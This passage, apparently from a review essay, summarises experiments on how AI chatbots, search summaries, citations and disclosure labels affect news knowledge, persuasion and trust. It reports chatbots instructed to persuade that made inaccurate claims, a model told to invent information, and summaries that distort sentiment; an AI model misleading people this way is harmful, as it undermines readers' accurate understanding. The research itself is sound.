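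The supplement to Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, which appears to cover the same experiment, gives more complicated results. GPT-4o helped to find and rank the articles, but both chatbots ran on Meta's Llama 3.1. People who used the chatbot with GPT-4o's articles gained about 0.41 of a standard deviation more knowledge than people who read the Google News list, and those who used the chatbot with Google's articles gained 0.33 more. People who only read GPT-4o's list gained almost no more than those who read Google's. Talking to a chatbot therefore seems to have raised knowledge, whichever system chose the articles.

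Participants probably did learn something. They "reported" higher knowledge gains, according to the abstract, which sounds like a self-rating, but the supplement includes a multiple-choice test with correct answers, and Furniturewala and colleagues, who used the same chatbot platform, also measured knowledge with a test. Some of what participants learned was closer to interpretation than fact, though, since one question asked which aspect of Joe Biden's environmental policy "has been deemed contradictory". Here too the chatbot had the test questions, and people who used it spent considerably longer on the task.

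The finding about misinformation is harder to interpret because the score is labeled "misinformation susceptibility" in one table and "misinformation discernment" in another. People who used the chatbot with GPT-4o's articles scored 0.19 of a standard deviation lower than readers of the Google News list, a difference that is barely statistically significant. If the score measures discernment, the chatbot made people worse at spotting falsehoods, but if it measures susceptibility, the chatbot made them better.

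The results by gender don't settle whether a higher score means better discernment or greater susceptibility. According to the abstract, participants who weren't men lost more discernment than men did. In the supplement, using that chatbot changed the score by about +0.09 for women and −0.33 for men. If a higher score means better discernment, men lost discernment and women didn't, which contradicts the abstract. If it means greater susceptibility, the gender claim fits the data better, but the main finding is backwards. People with higher cognitive ability tended to score higher, which weakly supports the first reading. Until the researchers clear this up, the evidence for a gain in knowledge is much stronger than the evidence for a loss of discernment.

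### What could explain the difference

Even if discernment did fall, the two experiments differed in ways that could account for their results.

| | Luettgau and colleagues | *The News with ChatGPT* |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Four long-running policy topics | News about parties and issues in the 2024 elections |
| Compared with | People's own web search | A list of articles from Google News |
| What the chatbot did | Answered questions | Tutored people using a set of articles |
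| Time spent | Less with the chatbot | More with the chatbot |
| Measure of discernment | Agreement with eight true and eight false statements | A misinformation score with conflicting labels |

The choice of articles may have contributed, since a chatbot can't correct a false belief if its articles don't address it. *The News with ChatGPT* also compared 592,008 articles that GPT-4o and Google News retrieved for political queries about eleven countries. GPT-4o's articles were less relevant and more often controversial, though slightly less partisan. However, the misinformation scores for the chatbot with GPT-4o's articles and the one with Google's were too close to show that the articles made a difference.

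The framing of the conversations is another possible cause. Each one covered a single party's "policies and achievements" on an issue, which invites favorable material about that party. Luettgau's participants, by contrast, had just rated a mix of true and false statements on their topics and may have looked for evidence on both. This could matter because, as Leung and Urminsky (2025) show in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, people often phrase a search in a way that reflects what they already believe, and Google, ChatGPT and Microsoft's AI-powered Bing all tend to return narrowly relevant results that reinforce the belief. Making the systems give broader answers worked better than trying to change how people search.

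A person who asks "Why has crime risen under this government?" could therefore get a misleading impression from either a chatbot or a search engine. An experiment that assigns the topic, or has people rate false statements about it first, may remove much of this problem. A better test for news would let people ask their own questions about a current story, then measure how much they believe true and false claims they hadn't seen beforehand.

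In *The News with ChatGPT*, both chatbots also raised confidence by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the Google News list, according to the supplement. The added confidence is reasonable if people knew more, but it could make them less careful about claims the conversation never covered. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the researchers didn't vary confidence separately from the conversation.

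### A summary at the top of the page

AI summaries in search results can affect people who never chose to use a chatbot. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,004 people in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, and registered their two main hypotheses in advance. Participants viewed mock search pages about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one that emphasized either the benefits or the harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

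Readers' attitudes moved toward the position of the summary. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits were more favorable and those who read about harms less favorable, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a benefits summary would be more favorable than a randomly chosen reader of a harms summary about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect.

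The summaries also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the summaries about harms. The effects of the summaries about benefits were small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of summary wasn't statistically clear either, so these results don't establish that warnings are more persuasive.

Placing the summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes, but did not detectably strengthen its effect on intentions or support for policies. Xu and colleagues had expected a stronger effect at the top because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information seen. Their results support this only weakly. When they analysed the two kinds of summary separately, only the one about harms had a clearly larger effect on attitudes at the top, by 0.17 of a standard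 deviation.

The benefits summaries had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew little about the issue and people who trusted AI in general. Summaries of news about an unfamiliar subject might also have more effect, since readers know fewer facts to weigh against the summary.

The experiment shows that a prominent one-sided paragraph can move attitudes. It doesn't show that the paragraph has to come from AI, because the comparison group saw a page with no summary, and a paragraph by a human editor might have worked just as well. Many real AI search answers are also more balanced than the one in the experiment, and an answer that sets out both sides should have a smaller effect. The AI Overviews that open with a plain yes or no are probably the closest to what Xu's participants saw.

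### What rewording does to a verdict

A summary can influence people just by changing the emphasis of the original. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of consumer products or AI summaries of them. When the reviews were positive, people said they would buy the product 52.3% of the time after reading the originals and 83.7% of the time after reading the summaries.

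Abeer Alessa and colleagues also found that models changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. One suggested cause is that language models give too much weight to the beginning of a text. Suppose a reviewer praises a camera in the first paragraph and complains about its battery in the fifth. A summary that keeps the praise and drops the complaint may contain no false statements, but it gives the reader less reason to hesitate about buying the camera.

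Length could explain some of the 31-point difference, because the experiment didn't include short summaries by people. Participants also only said what they intended to do, and might have read more carefully before spending their own money. The "60% hallucination rate" in the article's headline comes from a separate test in which models answered questions about the reviews, not from what the participants read.

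The experiment is indirect evidence about news, but news reports contain similar qualifications, and hedges were among the first things to disappear in Ghafouri and Ferrara's rewritings. If an article says that a plan might cut costs and the summary says that it will, readers could end up supporting the plan more. The effect could be much smaller on people who follow politics, because they often have an opinion already, whereas a reader choosing a camera is usually still looking for one.

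Rewording can also make people more willing to consider the other side's journalism. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested this with American readers and headlines from April 2025. When AI removed slant from the headlines, conservatives became more receptive and liberals didn't become less receptive. The study used only a small number of articles and didn't test the reverse case, such as liberals reading reworded Fox News headlines. Models predicted a larger effect than the study found.

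The researchers also warn that the method may fail with full articles, because readers could notice the mismatch between a neutral headline and slanted text. A browser summary would avoid that problem if it reduced the slant throughout, which Xia and colleagues found such summaries often do. But readers might then miss a cue that the original outlet was partisan. An experiment on how this affects belief would have to assign some people the full political article and others its summary, then test both groups on the facts and on their opinions.

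An AI system can also have a slant that nobody asked for. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* covers an experiment with 1,912 Americans, apparently the same one in which Karell and colleagues tested memory of the Seattle strike. The researchers distinguished between bias that a model picks up from its training text and bias that a user requests, for example by asking for a conservative account. Both can influence opinion, but a user who requests a slant knows to expect it. Few participants would have had firm opinions on such little-known events beforehand.

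### When a system has instructions to persuade

A political campaign or a government could build a chatbot instructed to persuade people, though most news products have no such instructions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes such a chatbot effective. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each model tried to persuade the participant to agree with a particular position. The researchers measured how much agreement with that position changed on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

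The researchers gave the models eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Adapting the argument to personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, although many people have worried about this kind of targeting.

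Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points of movement in opinion. This is possibly because every fact gives the listener another reason to agree, and few people can check twenty claims in the middle of a conversation. But the claims may not be the cause, since the researchers randomly assigned the strategies and not the number of claims. A model using an informative strategy may also sound more knowledgeable or write longer replies, and either could make it more persuasive. The correlation between claims and persuasion averaged 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were only eight strategies to compare.

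Models were less accurate when they gave more information. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices of model, training and strategy would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or more than six, would be inaccurate. The average system made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

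The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade more people. Accurate claims may therefore work just as well, and a developer might be able to make a system more truthful without making it less persuasive. However, models made more mistakes when they tried to produce many relevant facts.

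Luettgau's trial found no effect from instructing a chatbot to be persuasive, while Hackenburg's experiments, which involved some of the same researchers, found large effects. The results conflict less than they appear to. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the position the model defended. Luettgau and colleagues mainly measured belief in true and false statements, and compared the persuasive chatbot with another chatbot that also supplied information. A person can come to favor a policy more without changing their mind about any of those statements.

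Hackenburg's figures would overstate the effect of an ordinary news answer, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and the model defended one side throughout. But reading alone also had an effect. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. A news answer of the same length could have some of this effect if all its facts happened to favor one side. A user could also cause this unintentionally by asking only for evidence in favor of a policy.

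A chatbot that aims for balance may be able to inform people without changing their loyalties. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested one that answers questions about elections using retrieved documents. Its users learned more about where the parties stood, but their evaluations of the parties didn't change. Many people would want this from a news assistant, though a tool built only for elections is easier to keep balanced than one that has to cover everything.

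### How long the effects last

About 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of the GPT-4o conversations in Hackenburg's study remained a month later. Other effects of political conversation with AI have faded faster. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they cared about.

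When a chatbot from the opposing party agreed with people, they felt warmer toward that party. The gap between their feelings about the two parties averaged 47.5 points beforehand. It shrank by 5.3 points more than among people who talked with an agreeable chatbot from their own party. Participants' positions on the issue didn't change. At least a month later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on feelings about the parties.

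These experiments had different aims, so they can't show that changes in opinions about issues generally last longer than changes in feelings about parties. The results may have differed because Hackenburg's participants received arguments they could remember and use again, while Kim's participants had one pleasant surprise from a party they would hear about many more times. People who follow the news also meet competing arguments every day, which could gradually weaken the effect of a single AI answer. But if they use the same assistant every morning, small effects in the same direction could add up, which an experiment with a one-off conversation can't test.

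Warnings may offer some protection against deliberate persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some people read a general warning before a language model tried to change their attitudes or beliefs over at least three exchanges. In one experiment, another group also learned the model's specific motives. The researchers conclude that the warning helped people resist. A similar warning on every news answer might make people doubt accurate claims as well as false ones. To find out, researchers would have to measure how well people tell accurate claims from false ones, as well as whether they resist persuasion.

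### Spotting fakes with and without help

AI can also persuade people of the truth. In earlier work by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 22%, but the effect disappeared when the chatbot argued without presenting counterevidence. Rani, Danry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cite this work in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). They wanted to know whether such conversations also teach people to recognize false news on their own.

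A four-week study followed 67 people in the United States and Britain, with sessions at the beginning, after two weeks and at the end. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each an image with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which searched Google and tried to persuade them of the correct answer. Finally, they judged new items without help. The researchers had removed the items that their system got wrong in their checks, so participants practiced with an unusually reliable assistant.

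With the AI's help, people were about 21 percentage points more accurate than before the conversation. But when they later judged new items alone, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the final session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from mistaking fake news for real news.

The study can't show that AI made people worse at detecting fakes, because it had no group that did the same task without AI. Such a group might also have become bored or careless by the third 40-minute session, or found the later items harder. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. Only 67 of the original 105 participants remained in the analysis, and each judged just a few new items per session.

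Accuracy at the start of each session is a better guide to lasting skill, because people hadn't just finished a long conversation. It was 6.8 points lower in the final session than in the first, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the drop could be chance. The interval is also too wide to show clearly that accuracy measured after using AI fell more than accuracy measured before using it. A month of correct answers and explanations brought no clear improvement in people's unaided judgment, which agrees with the research on offloading.

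The task also differs from ordinary news reading. The fakes had AI-generated images, so participants could look for visual mistakes, such as inconsistent lighting, which a false sentence in an AI summary doesn't have. Participants also judged each item in isolation, whereas someone following a story can compare a new claim with earlier reports.

The way the AI talked to people may have affected how well they learned. When it asked guiding questions about a fake, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better on new fakes afterwards, as the generation effect would predict. But the researchers examined 21 kinds of conversational move, so a few would probably have looked useful by chance, and they didn't assign any of them at random. Participants weren't reliable judges of their own progress. Eighteen of them began the month skeptical of the AI and gradually came to believe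 that it was teaching them to spot fakes, although the group as a whole had become no better at it.

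## Experiments on trust and source cues

Readers can come to trust an AI answer more for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Their trust tracks accuracy only if they rely more on right answers than on wrong ones. If a link to a source made readers trust every answer more, it would not help them reject false ones, and it might not change how much they trust the cited outlet.

### Links that few people open

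Readers may treat a link beside a claim as evidence for it, even without opening the link. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in an experiment with 4,927 American adults, using text from Google's AI Overviews on nine public-affairs questions, such as whether gun control affects crime. Adding references made people trust the text more and made them more willing to share it. The increase was about the same when the references were broken or invented.

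The increase in trust was statistically clear for only three of the nine questions, the ones about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI. On other topics, such as gun control and immigration, people may already have firm opinions and judge an answer by whether it agrees with them. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answer, but this extra attention evidently didn't make them trust the bad references less.

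In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT anything they liked and rated their trust in each reply. Each reply came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with ones from other people's questions. People trusted replies with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations did not raise trust more than one did.

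Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 replies with citations, or about 10%. In the other 90%, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one, so the number alone probably produced most of the gain in trust. People who checked a citation tended to trust the reply less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them, but seeing an irrelevant address could also have lowered their trust.

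Source cues inside the text can also mislead readers. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) reports an experiment in which quotations from experts made people more likely to trust news articles, whether or not the articles were accurate. Naming witnesses in the text may help readers remember where information came from, but it could also make an invented quotation more convincing.

### What happens when people check

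In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 308 people difficult trivia questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to real and relevant web pages, some with both and some with neither.

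| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The difference in the last column measures how well people's trust matched the accuracy of the answers. It starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's false answers sounded more plausible than its true ones. Adding links raised the difference by about 16 points without an explanation, but by less than 8 points with one, and most AI answers about the news include an explanation. Even with both links and an explanation, people accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

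Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. Some of this added confidence almost certainly came from links that people had not read. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and the group opened one only about a quarter of the time. When Theta gave a correct answer without an explanation, links raised average confidence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, and people opened one in 28% of those cases. If only the people who opened a link had become more confident, they would have had to gain about 3.4 points on average, which is hard to believe.

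Opening a source did help. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly only 37% of the time, but people who had links and didn't open any did worse, at 24%. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may be partly because more careful people opened links. People who opened a link also spent about two minutes on a question, roughly twice as long as those who didn't.

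People also relied less on Theta when it contradicted itself. In the Brazil question, its explanation gave Brazil 213 million people and the whole continent 430 million, which would put about half the continent's population in Brazil. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictions and 83% of those that didn't. Only three questions produced contradictions, so the difference could be specific to those questions. But it suggests that merging conflicting news reports into one consistent answer may make people more likely to accept errors.

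Kim and colleagues used trivia that nobody had strong feelings about, whereas people reading news may check a surprising story more carefully or a welcome one less carefully. The links in the study also led to mostly accurate pages. Links in real news answers would probably be less helpful, given the sourcing problems in the EBU audit.

### Labels that show confidence

An AI system could instead display how likely its answer is to be right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several such factuality indicators in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person studied a screenshot of a chatbot's correct or incorrect answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer appeared with a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage, icons for its sources (with or without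 a sentence such as "Plant experts agree"), or no indicator.

People rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones, at 3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5. Simple confidence labels and source icons earned slightly more trust than percentages, but showing an indicator often did no better than showing none.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, almost exactly as much as a correct answer did. An indicator can therefore be as persuasive as the content it describes, but it is useful only if the confidence it shows matches how likely the answer is to be correct.

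Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been correct and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The differences between indicators disappeared, while correctness now had a very large effect on trust, of almost two standard deviations. News readers seldom learn whether an AI answer was correct, and when a correction does arrive, they may not connect it with the answer they read the day before.

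The team had also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. A few switched between meanings in the same interview. One person assumed that a confident chatbot had already checked its work. Because readers understand the number in so many ways, they can't reliably use it to judge how much checking is left to do.

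The experiment has limits as evidence about news. None of its questions concerned current events. Participants saw screenshots without working links, so the experiment measured the effect of seeing source icons, not of reading the sources. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which makes a chatbot, although the small effects they report do little to promote it.

Li and Aral colored passages of AI answers to show the model's level of certainty. This lowered trust, even when some of the coloring marked high certainty. A company that wants people to trust its answers may therefore have a commercial reason to add links and leave out signs of uncertainty, whether or not that helps readers.

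AI ratings can also affect trust in news from other sources. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people political news with AI-generated credibility scores. The scores influenced their judgments more than likes and shares did, and reduced the influence of party loyalty. Accurate scores would help readers, but a mistaken score could harm an honest outlet.

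### Unfolding the evidence behind a citation

If few people check sources because checking is slow, a better interface might make it quicker. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI answers about scientific research. It reveals the evidence in stages instead of sending readers straight from a citation to a long paper.

When a reader clicks on a sentence, the system splits it into separate claims. If the reader chooses a claim, colored bars show how many passages support or oppose it across all the papers the answer cites. The reader can read those passages and open any of them in the original document, with a short explanation of how it bears on the claim. If a passage merely cites another paper, the reader can expand the citation to see what that paper reported.

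Something similar could work for news. An AI answer might say that nine skiers died in the California avalanche and cite Michigan Public. Readers could expand the citation to trace the claim to NPR's report, and from there to Sheriff Shannan Moon's news conference. If another article gave an earlier toll, it would appear, with its date, as conflicting evidence.

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the interface on 15 students, mostly in doctoral or medical programs. Each student had ten minutes to examine the evidence for one claim with the new interface and ten minutes to do the same for another claim with ChatDOC, a program that answers questions about documents. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the claims an average score of 4.0 after the new interface and 2.9 after ChatDOC. The grader also found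 the claims rewritten after using the new interface more specific and more faithful to the sources.

The students also remembered more of the evidence after using the new interface. When asked whether particular findings had appeared in their sources, they answered correctly 51% of the time, compared with 17% after using ChatDOC. ChatDOC's score was low partly because "I don't recall" counted as wrong, and students chose it 60% of the time after using ChatDOC. When they answered yes or no, they were right about 85% of the time with the new interface and about 43% with ChatDOC, which is no better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the test favored the new interface, because they chose the findings from what it displayed.

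The study measured how well people understood the evidence but did not measure how much they trusted the answer. Understanding the evidence should help people match their trust to an answer's accuracy, but the students were told to examine a single claim for ten minutes, which few people do with a news story. Even then, only 7 of the 15 used the filter for contradicting evidence. The interface also relies on GPT-5.1 to find and classify the passages, so a reader who trusts its colored bars is still trusting a language model.

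### Labels on news that journalists make with AI

News organizations that use AI to write or edit articles must also choose whether to disclose it. Toff and Simon (2023) ran one of the early tests of how people respond to labels on AI-generated journalism. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reviews such experiments and describes a "transparency dilemma", in which outlets lose trust by disclosing that they use AI. In one experiment it reviews, readers trusted labeled articles less even though they judged them accurate and fair. Listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust.

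Prajod and colleagues tested whether giving more detail about AI's role would also help. They had ChatGPT make two versions of six real news articles, one with slight changes and one in which it wrote much of the text. Forty people read articles from a fictional outlet in three sessions. Nobody saw a disclosure in the first session. In the other two, half the participants saw one line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The rest saw a paragraph describing what the tool had done, with a note that human editors had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

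The one-line disclosure didn't noticeably change trust or the share of people who said they would subscribe. The paragraph-long disclosure lowered both, even though it said a person had checked the text. Readers may have noticed the long list of AI tasks more than the mention of an editor at the end. Still, about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version. People can want information that makes them trust a product less, so a publisher that looks only at subscriptions might wrongly conclude that readers don't want detailed disclosures.

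Participants could also spend a token to see which news organization's report an article was based on. They did this more often with the one-line disclosure than with none, and most often with the paragraph-long one. This resembles the pattern in Ding's experiment, where checking was associated with lower trust, but in interviews people said they looked up sources mainly because the topic interested them. The order of the sessions could also have contributed, because participants believed they had few tokens and may have saved them during the first session, which had no disclosure. The comparison between the line and the paragraph avoids this problem, but it is rough because each group had about 20 people.

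*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports the same team's eye-tracking results, apparently from the same sessions. People looked at the page for longer and moved their eyes around it more when it had the one-line disclosure than when it had none, particularly when AI had only edited the article. The detailed paragraph did not have this effect, although it added more text. Neither disclosure changed pupil size, which indicates mental effort, or participants' own ratings of how demanding the reading was.

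The researchers suggest that a short label leaves readers with an unanswered question, so they search the article for signs of AI. The one-line label for edited articles said only that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process", which is vague. But this explanation remains a guess, because the eye tracker recorded the whole page and not the disclosure alone. The results cover only 34 of the original 40 participants, because the other six said they had missed or skipped the disclosure in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. More people would presumably miss it when reading at home.

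A larger experiment suggests that labels on images matter even less. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, and with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and people were poor at remembering where the picture came from.

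These experiments apply only partly to chatbots. When a newsroom labels an article as involving AI, readers learn that a machine helped make something they expected people to write, but the outlet is still responsible for the article. People who open ChatGPT already know that a machine is writing, so they learn little from another notice. They do lose the outlet's responsibility for the wording, and an experiment that adds a label to an otherwise identical article doesn't reproduce that loss.

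Li and Aral come closest to connecting the two situations. They showed participants the same AI Overview text, presented to some as AI output and to others as ordinary search results. Participants trusted it less when it was presented as AI output, which suggests that the AI label affects trust independently of the wording. But the difference was statistically weaker in one of the researchers' own checks, and when they looked at topics separately, only the inflation question showed a clear drop in trust. The effect of the label may therefore be small by now, at least for search.

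### A newspaper warns its readers

People might also respond to AI by doubting everything they see online, which could either hurt a respected newspaper or send readers back to it. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a large German daily. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people, about 94% of them subscribers, took a short quiz from the newspaper. Half tried to pick out the AI-generated picture in three pairs of images. The others saw real photographs and guessed which countries they showed.

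Participants got 28% of the questions right in the AI quiz, compared with 88% in the quiz about countries. Afterwards they were 0.3 standard deviations more worried about misinformation and trusted every news source they were asked about slightly less, including SZ.

The fall in trust was very small. In a July 2026 presentation, Campante and colleagues put it at 0.05 of a standard deviation, half the figure in the 2025 paper. Both figures may be right, because ratings of the six individual outlets and platforms fell by about 0.04 to 0.07 of a standard deviation, while the average of all six fell by about 0.09. The average fell more by this measure because people differ less in their averages than in any single rating. SZ's own score fell by about 0.02 points, from roughly 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

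The researchers could track about 6,000 of the readers on SZ's website. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version made 2.5% more visits than the others. Over the first two weeks, the increase was about 1.5%, and the evidence for any effect was weak. The increase came from people who already read the paper heavily, while light readers didn't change their habits.

Five months later, about 12 more subscribers in every 1,000 still had a subscription in the AI quiz group than in the comparison group, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 21. Cancellations were rare in both groups, so this amounted to about a third fewer cancellations. The researchers, one of whom works at the newspaper, estimate that the effect would be worth 456,000 euros a year to it.

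Campante and colleagues explain the result with an economic model in which readers choose a source by how accurate they think it is compared with the alternatives. Suppose a reader thinks SZ is right 95% of the time and social media 70%, and the quiz lowers these estimates to 93% and 60%. The reader now trusts SZ less, but its advantage over social media has grown from 25 points to 33, so it is worth more to them.

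The trust ratings only weakly support this explanation. Trust in SZ fell by fewer points than trust in the tabloid *Bild*, but the two drops were about the same size relative to how much people's ratings varied. Readers may instead have appreciated the paper for warning them. The added worry seems to have been temporary, since a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation. The worry might still have started a reading habit that lasted longer.

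The results suggest that when people doubt the news in general, they can come to value a known outlet more, at least if they already pay for it. They don't show that people without a trusted newspaper would look for one. The quiz was also about pictures, and people may not respond the same way to false sentences in an AI answer. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) registers a second trial with SZ. That trial ended in October 2025 and could show whether the effect on subscriptions appears again.

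Readers who worry about fakes can open SZ's website because they know its name. Those who get SZ's reporting through an assistant may see only a small link to the newspaper, or no mention of it. The assistant could then benefit from SZ's reliability without giving readers a reason to return to SZ.

### Whether an assistant's mistakes harm the outlet it names

People seem to trust an AI answer more when they trust the outlet it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in Britain for AOP, an association of publishers. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source it cited, about 25% when they were neutral, and around 10% when they completely distrusted the source.

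Those figures fit the reasoning of the interviewees who told Nick Hagar that they could trust an AI answer because they trusted CNN. But the survey can't show that the outlet's name causes the trust, because people who trust established news may also trust AI more. The result also serves the publishers' interests, since Reeves uses it to argue that AI companies need the publishers' journalism and should pay fairly for it.

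If an outlet's reputation can make an AI answer more credible, a mistake in the answer might reduce trust in the outlet. No experiment seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence is a BBC survey of 2,000 British adults, reported by Press Gazette, in which people blamed news publishers as well as AI assistants for errors in the assistants' answers about the news. But people who say in a survey that a publisher shares the blame may not trust it less afterwards, especially if they have read it for years.

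The method that Warren and colleagues used could settle whether a chatbot's error also reduces trust in the news outlet it cites. When they revealed that a chatbot's answer was wrong, trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale. They did not ask about trust in a news outlet. A news version of the experiment could attribute the false sentence to the BBC for half the participants, then measure trust in both the BBC and the chatbot after revealing the error. Some participants could also see the BBC's original, accurate report, to test whether that restores trust.

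### A chatbot that offers both sides

Citing the BBC would do little to reassure people who deeply distrust established outlets. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, studied whether people who believe in conspiracy theories would accept news from a chatbot that showed several viewpoints. Their chatbot, Infobot, offered four mainstream and four "alternative" headlines about climate change. Two of the alternative ones alleged a secret plot by powerful people. Participants chose at least four of the eight headlines and read a summary of each.

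The main study analyzed data from 177 Americans, 84 with strong general beliefs in conspiracies and 93 with weak ones. The group with strong beliefs trusted Infobot more, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. They were also more interested in using such a chatbot again. The two groups held similar views on whether humans are warming the planet, so the team ran a second study with 58 people chosen for their beliefs about climate conspiracies. The 23 believers again trusted Infobot more than the 35 others.

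The studies don't show that people trust a chatbot more than a website, because no participants read the same summaries on an ordinary web page. Believers may just have liked seeing their own views next to mainstream ones. Participants also chose from prepared headlines, whereas a ChatGPT user can ask a leading question and get a one-sided answer. The studies excluded people with moderate beliefs, who probably make up most of the news audience.

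People's trust in Infobot did not show that its content was accurate, since half of its articles opposed the mainstream account of climate change. Dubey acknowledged in an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) that the balance people liked could give misleading views the same standing as the scientific consensus. An assistant could mention a fringe claim and explain why scientists reject it, but people who believe the claim might then trust the assistant less.

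Infobot also recorded how long people spent on each summary. In the larger study, people with strong conspiracy beliefs opened about as many mainstream articles as everyone else, but spent significantly less time reading them than reading the alternative ones.

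## Surveys and interviews about use and trust

People in these experiments used an AI system because a researcher gave them one. How much the results matter outside the experiments depends on how many people choose to get news this way and who they are.

The widest survey is the *Digital News Report*, which the Reuters Institute, a research center at the University of Oxford, publishes every year. The 2026 edition found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of respondents called AI their main source. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Weekly use was 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain, according to *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026). *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that the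 British figure was the lowest in the survey.

### Who asks a chatbot for the news

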